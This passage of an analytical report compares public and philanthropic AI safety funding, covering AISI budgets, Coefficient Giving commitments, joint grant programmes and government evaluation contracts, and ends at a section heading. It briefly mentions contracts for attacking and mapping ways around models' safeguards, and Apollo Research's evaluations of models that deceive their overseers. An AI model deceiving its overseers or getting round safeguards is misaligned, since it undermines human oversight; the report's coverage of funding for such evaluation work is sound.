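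Jointly funded programmes can also be counted twice. The US National Science Foundation's $20 million safety programme includes $5 million from Open Philanthropy, so counting the whole programme as public and the $5 million as philanthropic would give a total of $25 million. Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research started with £8 million from the government, and its partners included AISI, DSIT and the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*. If any of the £8 million came from a partner's own budget, adding the laboratory's funding to that budget would count that money twice.

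### Computing and pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. That is about 23 times its £66 million budget, but it shares the machines with many other researchers, so most of their value should not count as safety spending. If the machines last five years and AISI uses 5% of their capacity, its share would be worth £15 million a year. Including that amount would lower the 2025 ratio from 4.0 to 3.2.

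A nonprofit without access to a public supercomputer has to buy computing, often with grant money, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets. The same experiment can therefore add to the philanthropic total when a nonprofit runs it and add nothing to AISI's budget when AISI runs it on a public supercomputer.

Some philanthropic spending also helps government testers directly. Open Philanthropy reported in early 2025 that the British and American governments were already using some of the benchmarks from its $25 million programme. It also funded Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit whose team of software engineers designed evaluations for AISI. AISI's budget therefore understates the resources behind its tests, although no money is counted twice.

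Public money can also pay for more work because government labour is cheaper. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence spent £3.7 million on salaries in 2024/25 and had 46 employees soon afterwards, or about £80,000 each. The average may have been higher if it had fewer staff during the year.

AISI's technical staff cost perhaps £20 million a year. If a nonprofit had to pay them 50% more, the same work would cost it £10 million more, and AISI's £66 million budget would be equivalent to £76 million of nonprofit spending. The ratio would then be about 3.4. However, lower pay is a disadvantage if it means that AISI can't hire the people it wants or loses them sooner.

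### What counts as safety

The largest differences between published totals come from what they include. Coefficient Giving's 2025 total is $157 million for technical research alone, $351 million with security and fieldbuilding, and about $400 million in a rough count that probably includes AI policy.

Estimates for earlier years differ even more:

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
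| 2022 | $62m | Published technical safety grants, without evaluations |
| 2023 | $43m | Published technical safety grants, without evaluations |
| 2024 | $28m | Published technical safety grants to October, with evaluations |
| 2024 | $46m to $50m | Technical safety research, by the funder's own accounts |
| 2024 | $168m | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $157m | Technical safety research |
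| 2025 | $351m | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | About $400m | AI grants on its website, probably with policy |

For 2024, the highest figure is six times the lowest. Much of the difference between one source's $43 million for 2023 and another's $168 million for 2024 comes from what each source includes. Comparing the two would make it look as if giving had almost quadrupled in a year.

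The way Open Philanthropy filed its grants explains part of this. The £845,790 grant went to a programme that teaches engineering skills for alignment work, so most people would call it AI safety. But Open Philanthropy filed it under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", according to Longterm Wiki. *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* searched only the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so it would have missed grants like this one.

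A long-run total has the same weakness. Longterm Wiki (2026) repeats an estimate that Open Philanthropy spent about $336 million on AI safety from 2017 to 2024. Subtracting $168 million for 2024 leaves $168 million for the previous seven years. Published technical grants for 2022 and 2023 account for $106 million of that, even excluding evaluations, leaving about $62 million for 2017 to 2021. That includes the $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. The remaining $32 million or so looks too small for five years of giving by the field's largest donor, so the $336 million almost certainly has a narrower scope than the $168 million.

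Government spending is just as hard to classify. When the technology secretary renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected its focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). A survey limited to catastrophic risks would exclude the last two. Alongside alignment and control, the institute also lists research on how AI influences people and how society can adapt to it. If a quarter of its budget fell outside a strict definition, about £50 million would remain, and the ratio would rise from 4.0 to 5.3.

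One-off events can distort a single year's figures. The two-day summit at Bletchley Park cost the UK government £27.7 million, or about $37 million, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. That is not much less than Open Philanthropy's published technical grants for 2023, which totaled $43 million excluding evaluations. The summit helped start international cooperation on AI safety, but treating its cost as equivalent to research funding is hard to justify.

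### AISI against Coefficient Giving

The simplest comparison is between AISI's initial budget for 2025/26, £66 million, and Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025, $351 million. At $1.34 to the pound, AISI's budget was $88 million, so Coefficient Giving committed 4.0 times as much. Using AISI's revised budget of £69 million lowers the ratio to 3.8.

AISI's planned budget for 2026 is £60 million (about $80 million), while Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion. Using $1 billion, the ratio of Coefficient Giving's commitments to AISI's budget is 12.4. Nearly all the change in the ratio comes from Coefficient Giving's commitments, since AISI's budget fell by only 9%.

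HM Treasury has not said which years the extra £120 million in Britain's October 2026 Budget covers, so its effect on the 2026 ratio is uncertain. If £30 million arrives in 2026/27, AISI's budget for that year rises to £90 million ($121 million) and the ratio falls to 8.3. If the new money starts in April 2027, as seems more likely, the 2026 ratio stays at 12.4. Counting the whole £120 million in 2026 would reduce the ratio to 4.1, but would mix a one-year budget with pledged funding that probably covers several years.

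### Spreading grants over their terms

Annual payments are fairer to compare with an annual budget than multi-year commitments are. The grants to Epoch AI and Redwood Research total about $58 million a year. If Resolution's $160 million lasts three years, it adds about $53 million a year. The three grants add $298 million to Coefficient Giving's commitments but only $111 million to a typical year's payments. Counting these grants by annual payments instead of full commitments cuts the 2026 total from $1 billion to $813 million and the ratio from 12.4 to 10.1.

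This adjustment is incomplete, because Coefficient Giving will also make payments in 2026 on grants from earlier years. A better estimate applies the same payment schedule to all its grants. If the average grant is paid half in the year of the award and half in the next, Coefficient Giving would have paid half of its $168 million from 2024 and half of its $351 million from 2025 during 2025. The total would be $260 million, or 2.9 times AISI's budget.

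By the same method, Coefficient Giving would pay $676 million in 2026, or 8.4 times AISI's budget without the extra money. If its grants last three years on average, it would pay about $506 million, or 6.3 times that budget. Spreading the grants matters more in 2026 because commitments are growing quickly, so a larger part of each year's total is paid later. If Coefficient Giving stopped growing, its commitments and payments would gradually converge.

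### All public programmes against all funders

AISI and Coefficient Giving are each only part of the public and philanthropic totals. A fairly strict count of public spending for 2026 comes to $131 million: $80 million for AISI, up to $10 million for CAISI, about $20 million for Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, and about $20 million for the institutes in Canada, Singapore, Australia and India. Coefficient Giving alone will commit 7.6 times as much, and the eight philanthropic funders together about 13.4 times.

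The October Budget will narrow this difference if philanthropic giving stops growing. AISI's extra £120 million and the National Agentic Security Unit's £40 million would add about $71 million a year if the government spreads them over three years. The public total would then be $202 million, and the eight funders' 2026 commitments would be 8.7 times that amount.

A much broader definition of public funding narrows the gap. It could include all of NIST's AI work ($56 million a year), all the AI security measures in the Budget (£479 million over three years, or $214 million a year), and UK Research and Innovation's entire AI strategy (about $536 million a year). The public total would then be $927 million a year, and philanthropists would commit only 1.9 times as much. Including American defence research and European Union grants, which have no usable annual figures, could close the rest of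 the gap.

The broad total is a poor measure of safety funding because much of it pays for other work. A consistent comparison would also need to add Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants and much of the OpenAI Foundation's spending on other causes to the philanthropic total.

| Year | Public money | Philanthropic money | Philanthropic dollars per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AISI's first budget, $88m | Coefficient Giving's commitments, $351m | 4.0 |
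| 2025 | AISI's first budget, $88m | Coefficient Giving's technical research only, $157m | 1.8 |
| 2025 | AISI's first budget, $88m | AI grants on Coefficient Giving's website, $400m | 4.5 |
| 2025 | AISI's first budget, $88m | Coefficient Giving's estimated payments, $260m | 2.9 |
| 2025 | Five years of promises to AISI, $410m | Coefficient Giving's commitments, $351m | 0.9 |
| 2025 | Safety institutes and Safeguarded AI, $134m | Eight funders' commitments, $499m | 3.7 |
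| 2026 | AISI without extra money, $80m | Coefficient Giving's commitments, $1bn | 12.4 |
| 2026 | AISI with £30m extra, $121m | Coefficient Giving's commitments, $1bn | 8.3 |
| 2026 | AISI without extra money, $80m | Coefficient Giving's estimated payments, $506m to $676m | 6.3 to 8.4 |
| 2026 | Safety institutes and Safeguarded AI, $131m | Eight funders' commitments, $1.76bn | 13.4 |
| 2026 | Broad AI research and security, $927m | Eight funders' commitments, $1.76bn | 1.9 |

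The 2025 figure for safety institutes excludes Australia's, which the government announced that November, and includes an assumed $10 million for CAISI, based on weak evidence. None of the public or philanthropic figures includes company spending on safety, so these ratios don't show any funder's share of all AI safety spending.

The definition of public safety spending makes the largest difference, changing the 2026 public total sevenfold. Counting several years of promises instead of one year's budget multiplies AISI's 2025 figure by almost five. Moving from 2025 to 2026 triples the basic ratio, and the choice of which grants to include changes Coefficient Giving's 2025 total by a factor of 2.5. The exchange rate changes the figures by less than a tenth. Disputes about whether governments or philanthropists pay more are therefore usually about scope or multi-year promises, and more precise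 accounts would not settle them.

### A rule for reading these ratios

A ratio of public to philanthropic funding is reliable only if both figures cover the same 12 months, both count either payments or commitments, and both use the same definition of safety. Otherwise, a difference of less than about two to one means little. A comparison of who keeps independent research groups open must also exclude what governments spend on their own staff and computers. Even if a third of AISI's 2025/26 budget reached outside groups, that would be about $31 million, and Coefficient Giving committed more than 11 times as much in 2025.

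## Public grants to outside researchers

AISI has run three grant programmes for outside researchers, worth about £36 million. British public money probably makes up no more than two-thirds of that, because companies, philanthropists and other governments paid for much of the largest programme, the Alignment Project. In the United States, Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the money for a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme on AI safety. All four programmes are now closed to applicants.

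| Programme | Money | Applications | Awards | Upper limit per grant | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | £4m | Over 300 | 20 | £200,000 | Mostly British universities |
| Challenge Fund | £5m | Unclear | Unclear | £200,000 | Open to universities and nonprofits worldwide |
| Alignment Project | £27m, partly public | Over 800 | 60 | Usually £1m | Universities and nonprofits in eight countries |
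| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $20m, including $5m from Open Philanthropy | Unclear | 11 in the first round | $1.5m | American universities |

### Systemic AI Safety Grants

AISI announced its first grant programme, for research on systemic safety, at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Systemic safety here means protecting the hospitals, financial markets and other systems that use AI, as well as making the models themselves safer. The government set aside £4 million for a first phase and planned to raise the total to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

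UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) ran most of the competition. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose the final 20.

Universities lead 17 of the 20 projects. The Alan Turing Institute, the health technology firm Newton's Tree and the Health and Safety Executive, a government agency, lead the other three. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) required applicants to be based in Britain but allowed them to have partners abroad. None of the lead organisations is one of the specialist safety nonprofits that depend on EA-linked funders, so the programme did little to reduce that dependence. Some of the academics may already have had philanthropic grants, but AISI's list of awards does not include recipients' other funding.

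Much of the research would fall outside a strict definition of AI safety. One project trains union workers to recognise AI risks, and others study disinformation, privacy and the use of AI in court decisions. Perhaps a third of the projects would meet the definition, including research on the safety of AI agents that operate computers and on how groups of agents compete or cooperate.

AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) refers to a second phase, but AISI lists awards only for the 20 first-phase projects. AISI may have spent the remaining £4.5 million on its later programmes, or may never have spent it.

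### The Challenge Fund

The £5 million Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 to researchers and nonprofits worldwide, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. An American safety nonprofit could now apply for £50,000 to £200,000, even if it could not have led a systemic safety project.

According to AISI's *Grants*, an applicant sends a short expression of interest and hears back within two to four weeks. Applicants who pass this stage spend about two weeks writing a full proposal with an AISI researcher, called a research sponsor, and AISI decides within another four weeks. The whole process should therefore take eight to ten weeks, about as long as the philanthropic fund Lightcone Commons takes.

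AISI asked for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". In principle, this rule prevents public money from replacing donations. It is hard to enforce because every applicant has a reason to say their work depends on the grant, and AISI can't easily find out what a foundation would have funded.

AISI normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. A university can easily cover a researcher's salary until the money arrives. A small nonprofit may need savings or a philanthropic grant to do the same, so it may need a donor before it can accept public money.

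The fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to the government's procurement website, Contracts Finder (2025). AISI offered the £5 million but may have spent less, as it is unclear how many projects the fund supported.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with over £15 million, then worth about $20 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave to technical alignment and oversight research in 2024. Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants totaled about $50 million that year, so the comparison leaves out most of them. Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its main funder. Still, £15 million was a large sum for alignment research at the time.

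By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, or about $36 million. Coefficient Giving committed more than four times that amount to technical safety research in 2025 alone.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its research sponsors helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a separate board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded, about 7% of all applications. If the whole £27 million went to those projects, the average grant was £450,000, more than twice the maximum in the earlier programmes.

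Many recipients came to alignment research from other fields. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should remember or forget. A team led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. These researchers already had secure academic careers, so the grants probably did more to bring new people into the field than to keep existing safety groups open.

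LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is closer to the organisations philanthropists usually support. It is developing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, though AISI planned to consider conflicts of interest when assessing applications.

It is unclear how many of the 60 recipients already had philanthropic money. Applicants could combine the grant with other funding if they declared it, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). As with the Challenge Fund, payment was normally in arrears, which favoured organisations that already had money.

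The same rules required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation. AISI said it could match independent researchers with a host, but they could not receive the money directly, whereas they can from the Long-Term Future Fund. Grantees also could not use the money for lobbying or staff training.

AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. Government accounting may explain the difference. AISI planned to choose the projects in November 2025, so a four-month project would have ended around the close of the financial year in March. It was willing to consider later starts, but a few months is too short for most organisations to hire someone new. If AISI kept to its recommendation, researchers who needed more time had to rely on the other backers.

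### Who paid for the Alignment Project

AISI led the Alignment Project but did not pay for all of it. Of the backers' contributions, only OpenAI's, Canada's and Amazon's have published values.

| Backer | Type of funder | Joined | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, UKRI and ARIA | British public bodies | July 2025 | Unclear |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | Canadian public bodies and a research organisation | July 2025 | C$1m (about £0.5m) |
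| Australia's AI safety institute | Australian public body | February 2026 | Unclear |
| OpenAI | AI company | February 2026 | $7.5m (about £5.6m) |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing company | July 2025 | Up to £5m in computing credits |
| Anthropic | AI company | July 2025 | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Technology company | February 2026 | Unclear |
| Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures | Philanthropic funders | July 2025 | Unclear |
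| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Renaissance Philanthropy | Philanthropic funders | February 2026 | Unclear |
| Safe AI Fund | Venture capital investor | July 2025 | Unclear |
| Sympatico Ventures | Venture capital investor | February 2026 | Unclear |

British public bodies probably supplied at most about half of the £27 million. Canada contributed part of the first £15 million, leaving no more than about £14.5 million from British public bodies. AISI announced the other £12 million together with the new backers, none of them British public bodies. If the new backers supplied all of it, the British share was at most 54%. The true share is probably lower, since Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and others also supported the project from the start.

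The British share would be even smaller if the £15 million included Amazon's £5 million of credits. British public bodies would then have supplied at most £9.5 million, or 35% of the final total. At the launch, the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* listed the credits as one of three kinds of support, alongside grants and venture capital. AISI's rules described the £15 million as money for research proposals, which suggests that the credits were extra.

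The Challenge Fund and the British share of the Alignment Project come to at most £19.5 million, equal to 28% of AISI's revised budget for 2025/26. The share of that budget spent on these grants to outside researchers was probably well below 28%, because UKRI and ARIA may have paid part of the British share and some payments would have fallen in later years. Any contracts with outside groups would be additional.

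OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money was for more of the projects that had already passed the review. At the average grant size, its £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. OpenAI also said that its contribution would not influence the selection process. Because a government institute chooses the projects, this funding could suit a researcher who wants to study the weaknesses of OpenAI's models.

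Other funders may have had more say. AISI told applicants that some funders might use additional methods to score proposals, and that grant agreements would be between the recipient's institution and the "funder(s)". For-profit companies could also seek venture capital, giving an investor a stake in the business. A successful applicant could therefore be dealing with a foundation or investor, although the project carried AISI's name.

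Canada in effect used the Alignment Project, a British competition, to choose Canadian projects for its own research programme. Its government announced C$1 million in funding when the competition began (Government of Canada, 2025). *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reported that four Canadian projects would receive up to C$165,000 a year each. At the maximum rate, the money would last about 18 months.

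Coefficient Giving is not among the backers of AISI's Alignment Project. However, Redwood Research, which relies on Coefficient Giving, has had some influence on this government programme because Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, is on the project's advisory board.

### The cancelled second round

In February 2026, ministers expected to open a second round of the Alignment Project that summer, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI later closed applications and wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. The team that ran the project has left AISI, which may be part of the reason.

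Money may be another reason. In February the government said £27 million was available for research, which could have included a second round. AISI now says it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round, so another round of the same size would need new money from AISI or its partners.

AISI expects to run more academic grant programmes but has not announced their dates or size. Applications to the Alignment Project closed on 10 September 2025, and neither it nor the two earlier programmes has taken applications since. An organisation that had planned to replace a donor's grant with one from AISI would have had to wait more than a year. Some of the extra £120 million from the October 2026 Budget could pay for new grants.

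### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The United States tried joint funding two years before Britain. In February 2023 the NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures invited proposals for research on making machine learning systems safe. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $10 million in each of fiscal 2023 and 2024. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. Larger ones could receive up to $1.5 million over four years but had to include an experiment on a real system.

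Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers. This was a quarter of the total, but the donors had no vote on which projects the NSF funded. They could observe the review process and read the reviews without the reviewers' names. The donors' employees could not take part in proposals. Recipients had to acknowledge the donors' support in their publications, and the NSF shared progress reports with the donors.

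The donors may have had more influence on the subject of the competition. The call covered systems that competently pursue objectives their designers did not intend, a central worry of alignment researchers, and ways to inspect a model's internal workings for unexpected behaviour. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers and research that would improve safety only as a side effect of making a system more accurate.

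In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 university projects, slightly more than it had planned. The average award was about $1 million, compared with about $600,000 for the Alignment Project. Most of the projects concern self-driving cars, robots, power grids and similar machinery, and two are mainly about generative AI. The programme therefore supported established academic research on reliability more than it supported the smaller field that Open Philanthropy usually funded.

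The results of the second round are less clear. About $9 million of the planned $20 million remained for it, and proposals were due in January 2024. The NSF has since archived the programme, so researchers can no longer apply. One award supported by the partnership runs until July 2027, according to the NSF.

### What joint funding adds

Joint programmes are easy to mistake for purely public spending. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* described the £27 million as money for AISI's work without separating the public and private shares. Counting all of it as British government funding would probably overstate the government's contribution by at least £12.5 million.

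Funding shares are also a poor guide to influence. Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of the American programme's costs but could not choose any of its projects. AISI paid at most about half of the Alignment Project's costs, yet its staff wrote the research agenda, shortlisted the applicants and helped them improve their proposals. A government body can therefore gain influence over research that donors and companies pay for.

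Whether joint funding increases the total depends on what each partner would have done otherwise. Open Philanthropy's $5 million came with $15 million of public money, but the NSF already funded research on reliable machine learning and might have supported some of the same academics without the partnership. Schmidt Sciences had its own AI safety grants before the Alignment Project began, so part of its contribution may be money it would have spent on safety anyway. OpenAI's $7.5 million is more likely to have increased funding for independent research, because OpenAI does most of its alignment work in-house and could easily have spent the money on its own staff.

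## Public contracts with evaluation and research nonprofits

AISI and the taskforce that preceded it have awarded at least £16.5 million in contracts for evaluations, research and related services since September 2023. Nonprofits won about £6.4 million of this, mostly through a single £5 million award to Rethink Priorities UK, which was probably acting as the legal host for Apollo Research. Public contracts seem to provide only a small part of the income of the evaluation nonprofits that publish enough information to judge, though Apollo may be an exception.

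### How a government buys an evaluation

A grant supports work a researcher has proposed, while a contract buys something the government has asked for, at an agreed price and usually by an agreed date. British officials advertise both on the same website. DSIT (2025) listed AISI's Challenge Fund there with the procedure "GRANT" and the contract type "Not applicable". Philanthropists sometimes use contracts too. Open Philanthropy recommended one worth $612,185 for Rethink Priorities to research AI governance, partly to inform its own grantmaking.

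AISI's £950,000 contract with the consultancy Deloitte is a typical purchase. According to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), the supplier writes questions and tasks about chemistry and biology, and rules for grading the answers. It also finds human experts to attempt the tasks, so AISI can compare a model's performance with theirs. AISI gives detailed guidance on each item.

The government can choose a supplier in three main ways. In an open competition, any qualified organisation can bid, as three did for the Deloitte contract. Under a framework, the government approves a list of suppliers in advance and a department buys from that list, usually after a smaller competition. A direct award skips competition and needs a legal justification. DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) justified a direct award by claiming that, for technical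 reasons, only the security company Trail of Bits could do the work. DSIT (2024) gave the same reason for choosing FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco.

### AISI's contracts

| Supplier | Sum | Dates | Work | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits (company) | £406,100 | Awarded September 2023 | Cyber evaluations | Direct award |
| FutureHouse (nonprofit) | £235,084 | Awarded January 2024 | Biology evaluations | Direct award |
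| Pattern Labs (company) | £293,151 | February to April 2024 | Cyber evaluations and advice on safeguards | Direct award |
| Deloitte (company) | £400,000 | Awarded July 2024 | Chemistry and biology benchmarks | Framework, four bids |
| Pattern Labs (company) | £459,875 | September 2024 to June 2025 | Attacks on models' safeguards, and defences | Framework |
| Smarter Society (company) | £2.3m | October 2024 to March 2025 | Running an evaluation fund | Framework |
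| Faculty (company) | £298,630 | November 2024 to March 2025 | Mapping ways around models' safeguards | Framework |
| Deloitte (company) | £950,000 | Awarded February 2025 | Chemistry and biology evaluations | Open competition, three bids |
| Mila (nonprofit) | £720,000 | Announced May 2025 | International AI Safety Report | Direct award |
| Rethink Priorities UK (nonprofit) | £5m | Awarded July 2025 | Cyber and autonomy research and evaluations | Framework, 18 bids |
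| Prolific (company) | £5m | Awarded August 2025 | Recruiting study participants | Framework, two bids |
| SaferAI (nonprofit) | £63,543 | Awarded October 2025 | Review of AISI's risk assessment methods | Direct award |
| RAND Europe (nonprofit) | £348,959 | Unclear | Monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure | Unclear |

The list is probably incomplete because contract notices can appear late. DSIT (2025) published the notice for the Smarter Society contract almost a year after awarding it.

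Ordinary companies won at least £7.8 million, excluding the evaluation fund. They include Faculty, a British AI company that DSIT (2024) hired to study how attackers could get around the defences of commercial models. Of the nonprofits, Rethink Priorities has clear origins in effective altruism (EA), and SaferAI, a small group in Paris, probably does too. The two won about 31% of the money. Excluding the Rethink Priorities contract, organisations with EA origins won less than 1% of the remaining money.

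One of the two £5 million contracts pays Rethink Priorities for specialist research. The other pays Prolific to recruit people for experiments, including about 20 studies of whether AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, according to DSIT (2025). Those studies alone need about 4,000 participants for roughly four hours each, so much of the Prolific contract goes to members of the public.

AISI has also used contracts to try out suppliers. Its first contract with Pattern Labs was for £195,434, and AISI raised this by 50% when it extended the work to April 2024 (DSIT, 2024). It hired the company again in September 2024. Under the second contract, the company's researchers met an AISI researcher every week and could deliver reports, code and sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse (DSIT, 2024).

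The evaluation fund is harder to classify. AISI wanted many more tests of dangerous capabilities than it could write itself, so it paid Smarter Society to run a fund that bought them from others. Administration alone is unlikely to have cost £2.3 million over five months, so most of the money probably went to the people who wrote the tests, whose names are not in the notice. If they all worked for nonprofits, the nonprofit share of the contracts would rise from 39% to 53%.

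The contract with Mila, a Canadian research institute, also funds payments to other people, in this case the writers who work on the International AI Safety Report. AISI runs the secretariat for the report, an evidence review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) says AISI needed an outside organisation to recruit, employ and pay the report's writers. Stotles' *International Resource* lists Mila as the supplier, and Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* lists RAND Europe as the supplier for the work on critical infrastructure.

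Official partners do not necessarily receive contracts. The taskforce had 11 partners in 2023, according to OpenMined, a nonprofit that was one of them. The others included Apollo Research, Redwood Research and ARC Evals, now called METR. Of the 11, only Trail of Bits, Faculty and RAND, through its European arm, are in the table under their own names.

### The £5 million award to Rethink Priorities

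Rethink Priorities is a research organisation best known for comparing charitable causes. It is also a fiscal sponsor, which means it gives other projects a legal home and handles their money and administration for a fee. Rethink Priorities says it sponsored or incubated seven projects in 2024, including Apollo Research and Epoch AI.

Rethink Priorities almost certainly did not carry out the AISI contract with its own AI team. The contract is worth about $6.7 million, while Rethink Priorities expected to spend only about $25,000 on AI strategy in 2025, and $5.75 million on all its own research and operations. The contract calls for research and evaluations on AI models' cyber and autonomous capabilities, which would have required a large technical team.

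Apollo Research is the most likely recipient. It evaluates advanced models, especially for signs that they deceive the people overseeing them, and its donation page described it as a project of Rethink Priorities. However, DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists only Rethink Priorities UK. Another Rethink Priorities project could have won the contract, or several could be sharing it.

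The contract's annual value is also unclear because DSIT's notice gives no end date. DSIT first estimated the total at £2.5 million, then awarded £5 million. AISI scored bids 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on social value. Of the 18 bidders, 13 were small or medium-sized organisations, so AISI had many alternatives to the large consultancies.

If Apollo did win the money, some of it may no longer go to a nonprofit. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also has a public purpose. It is unclear whether the contract moved with it.

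### European contracts

The EU AI Office made €9.08 million available for outside help with AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. It divided the work into six contracts, or lots. Five each cover one type of risk: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, wider effects on society, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The sixth is for software to test AI agents.

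For each risk, the supplier helps the AI Office identify how harm might happen and decide what level of risk would be unacceptable, then builds tests to measure that risk. Under the terms in the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, the new tests stay private to the Commission, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers. The supplier also adapts public tests, briefs officials on new models and incidents, and carries out more complex evaluations on request.

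A group led by the nonprofit FAR.AI won the CBRN contract. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and the subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. The CBRN lot had a budget of about €1.8 million over three years, or about €600,000 a year for the six organisations.

FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for the work on manipulation. The contract on AI's wider social effects went to an ordinary consultancy, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). Nonprofits with EA ties therefore seem to compete best for work on catastrophic risks, where few ordinary consultancies have much experience.

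### American agreements

NIST buys some evaluations through basic ordering agreements, which set the terms for future orders but don't guarantee any. It planned to sign such agreements with several suppliers for tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, according to GovSignals' *DEVELOP EVALUATIONS AND BENCHMARKS FOR ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES*. Each agreement would last one year, with options for four more years.

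The headline value of such an agreement can be far higher than the money committed under it. SecureBio's, signed in August 2025, has a ceiling of $3 million, but Federal Compass' *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA* recorded only $331,800 in obligations, about 11% of that. Signature Science (2025), a Texas company rather than a nonprofit, announced a similar agreement with a $3 million ceiling. The two suppliers may share one ceiling, in which case adding their agreements together would double count it.

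Other American agreements provide no income. CAISI signed a cooperative research agreement with OpenMined, which builds software for analysing data without exposing it, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. American law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and equipment to such a partnership but not pay the partner. CAISI also has access agreements with developers, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*), but these do not fund independent evaluators either.

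### How much of their income is public

No precise share is available for any of the main evaluation nonprofits, but their funding statements allow some rough estimates.

| Organisation | Known public income | Public share of all income | Money from AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Support from AISI, and an EU contract | Unclear, with only a "small part" from the EU | Refuses payment but accepts free model use |
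| Epoch AI | Work for DSIT, ARIA and the EU AI Office | Probably a few per cent | Accepts payment for projects |
| FAR.AI | Two EU projects | CBRN contract equal to at most about 7% of 2025 commitments | Accepts grants from an industry-backed fund |
| SecureBio | NIST and EU contracts | Unclear | Sells licences and evaluation services |
| Apollo Research | Possibly the £5m AISI contract | Unclear, possibly large | Asks for market rates |

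METR says it is "funded by donations". It lists AISI among its supporters, which suggests a grant more than an ordinary contract, but gives no amount. A contract to advise the EU AI Office on loss of control provides only a small part of its income. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, so it has several large funders outside effective altruism.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $50 million in donations with stated amounts since 2022, about 96% of it from Coefficient Giving. Epoch doesn't publish what its government clients paid. It received about $10 million in listed donations in 2025, so even $200,000 from governments would have been about 2% of its income that year.

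FAR.AI's CBRN contract is worth €1.8 million, or about $2.1 million, which equals 7% of the $30 million in commitments it raised in 2025. FAR.AI's own share of the contract must be smaller because it has five partners and subcontractors to pay. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists no government among its principal supporters.

SecureBio may depend more on customers. Its *2025 in Review* reports licensing tests to several AI developers, running evaluations for them and receiving grants from an industry body. SecureBio (2026) described the European contract as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after CAISI's. The government share of its income cannot be calculated without the total.

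Public money could make up a larger share of funding at Apollo than at the other organizations. The AISI contract is worth slightly more than the $6.45 million that all seven of Rethink Priorities' sponsored or incubated projects expected to spend in 2024. If Apollo received the whole contract over two years, it would have about $3.4 million a year in public money. Apollo's donation page said it relied "primarily on philanthropic funding", but the page was written before Apollo became a company.

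### Rules on accepting money

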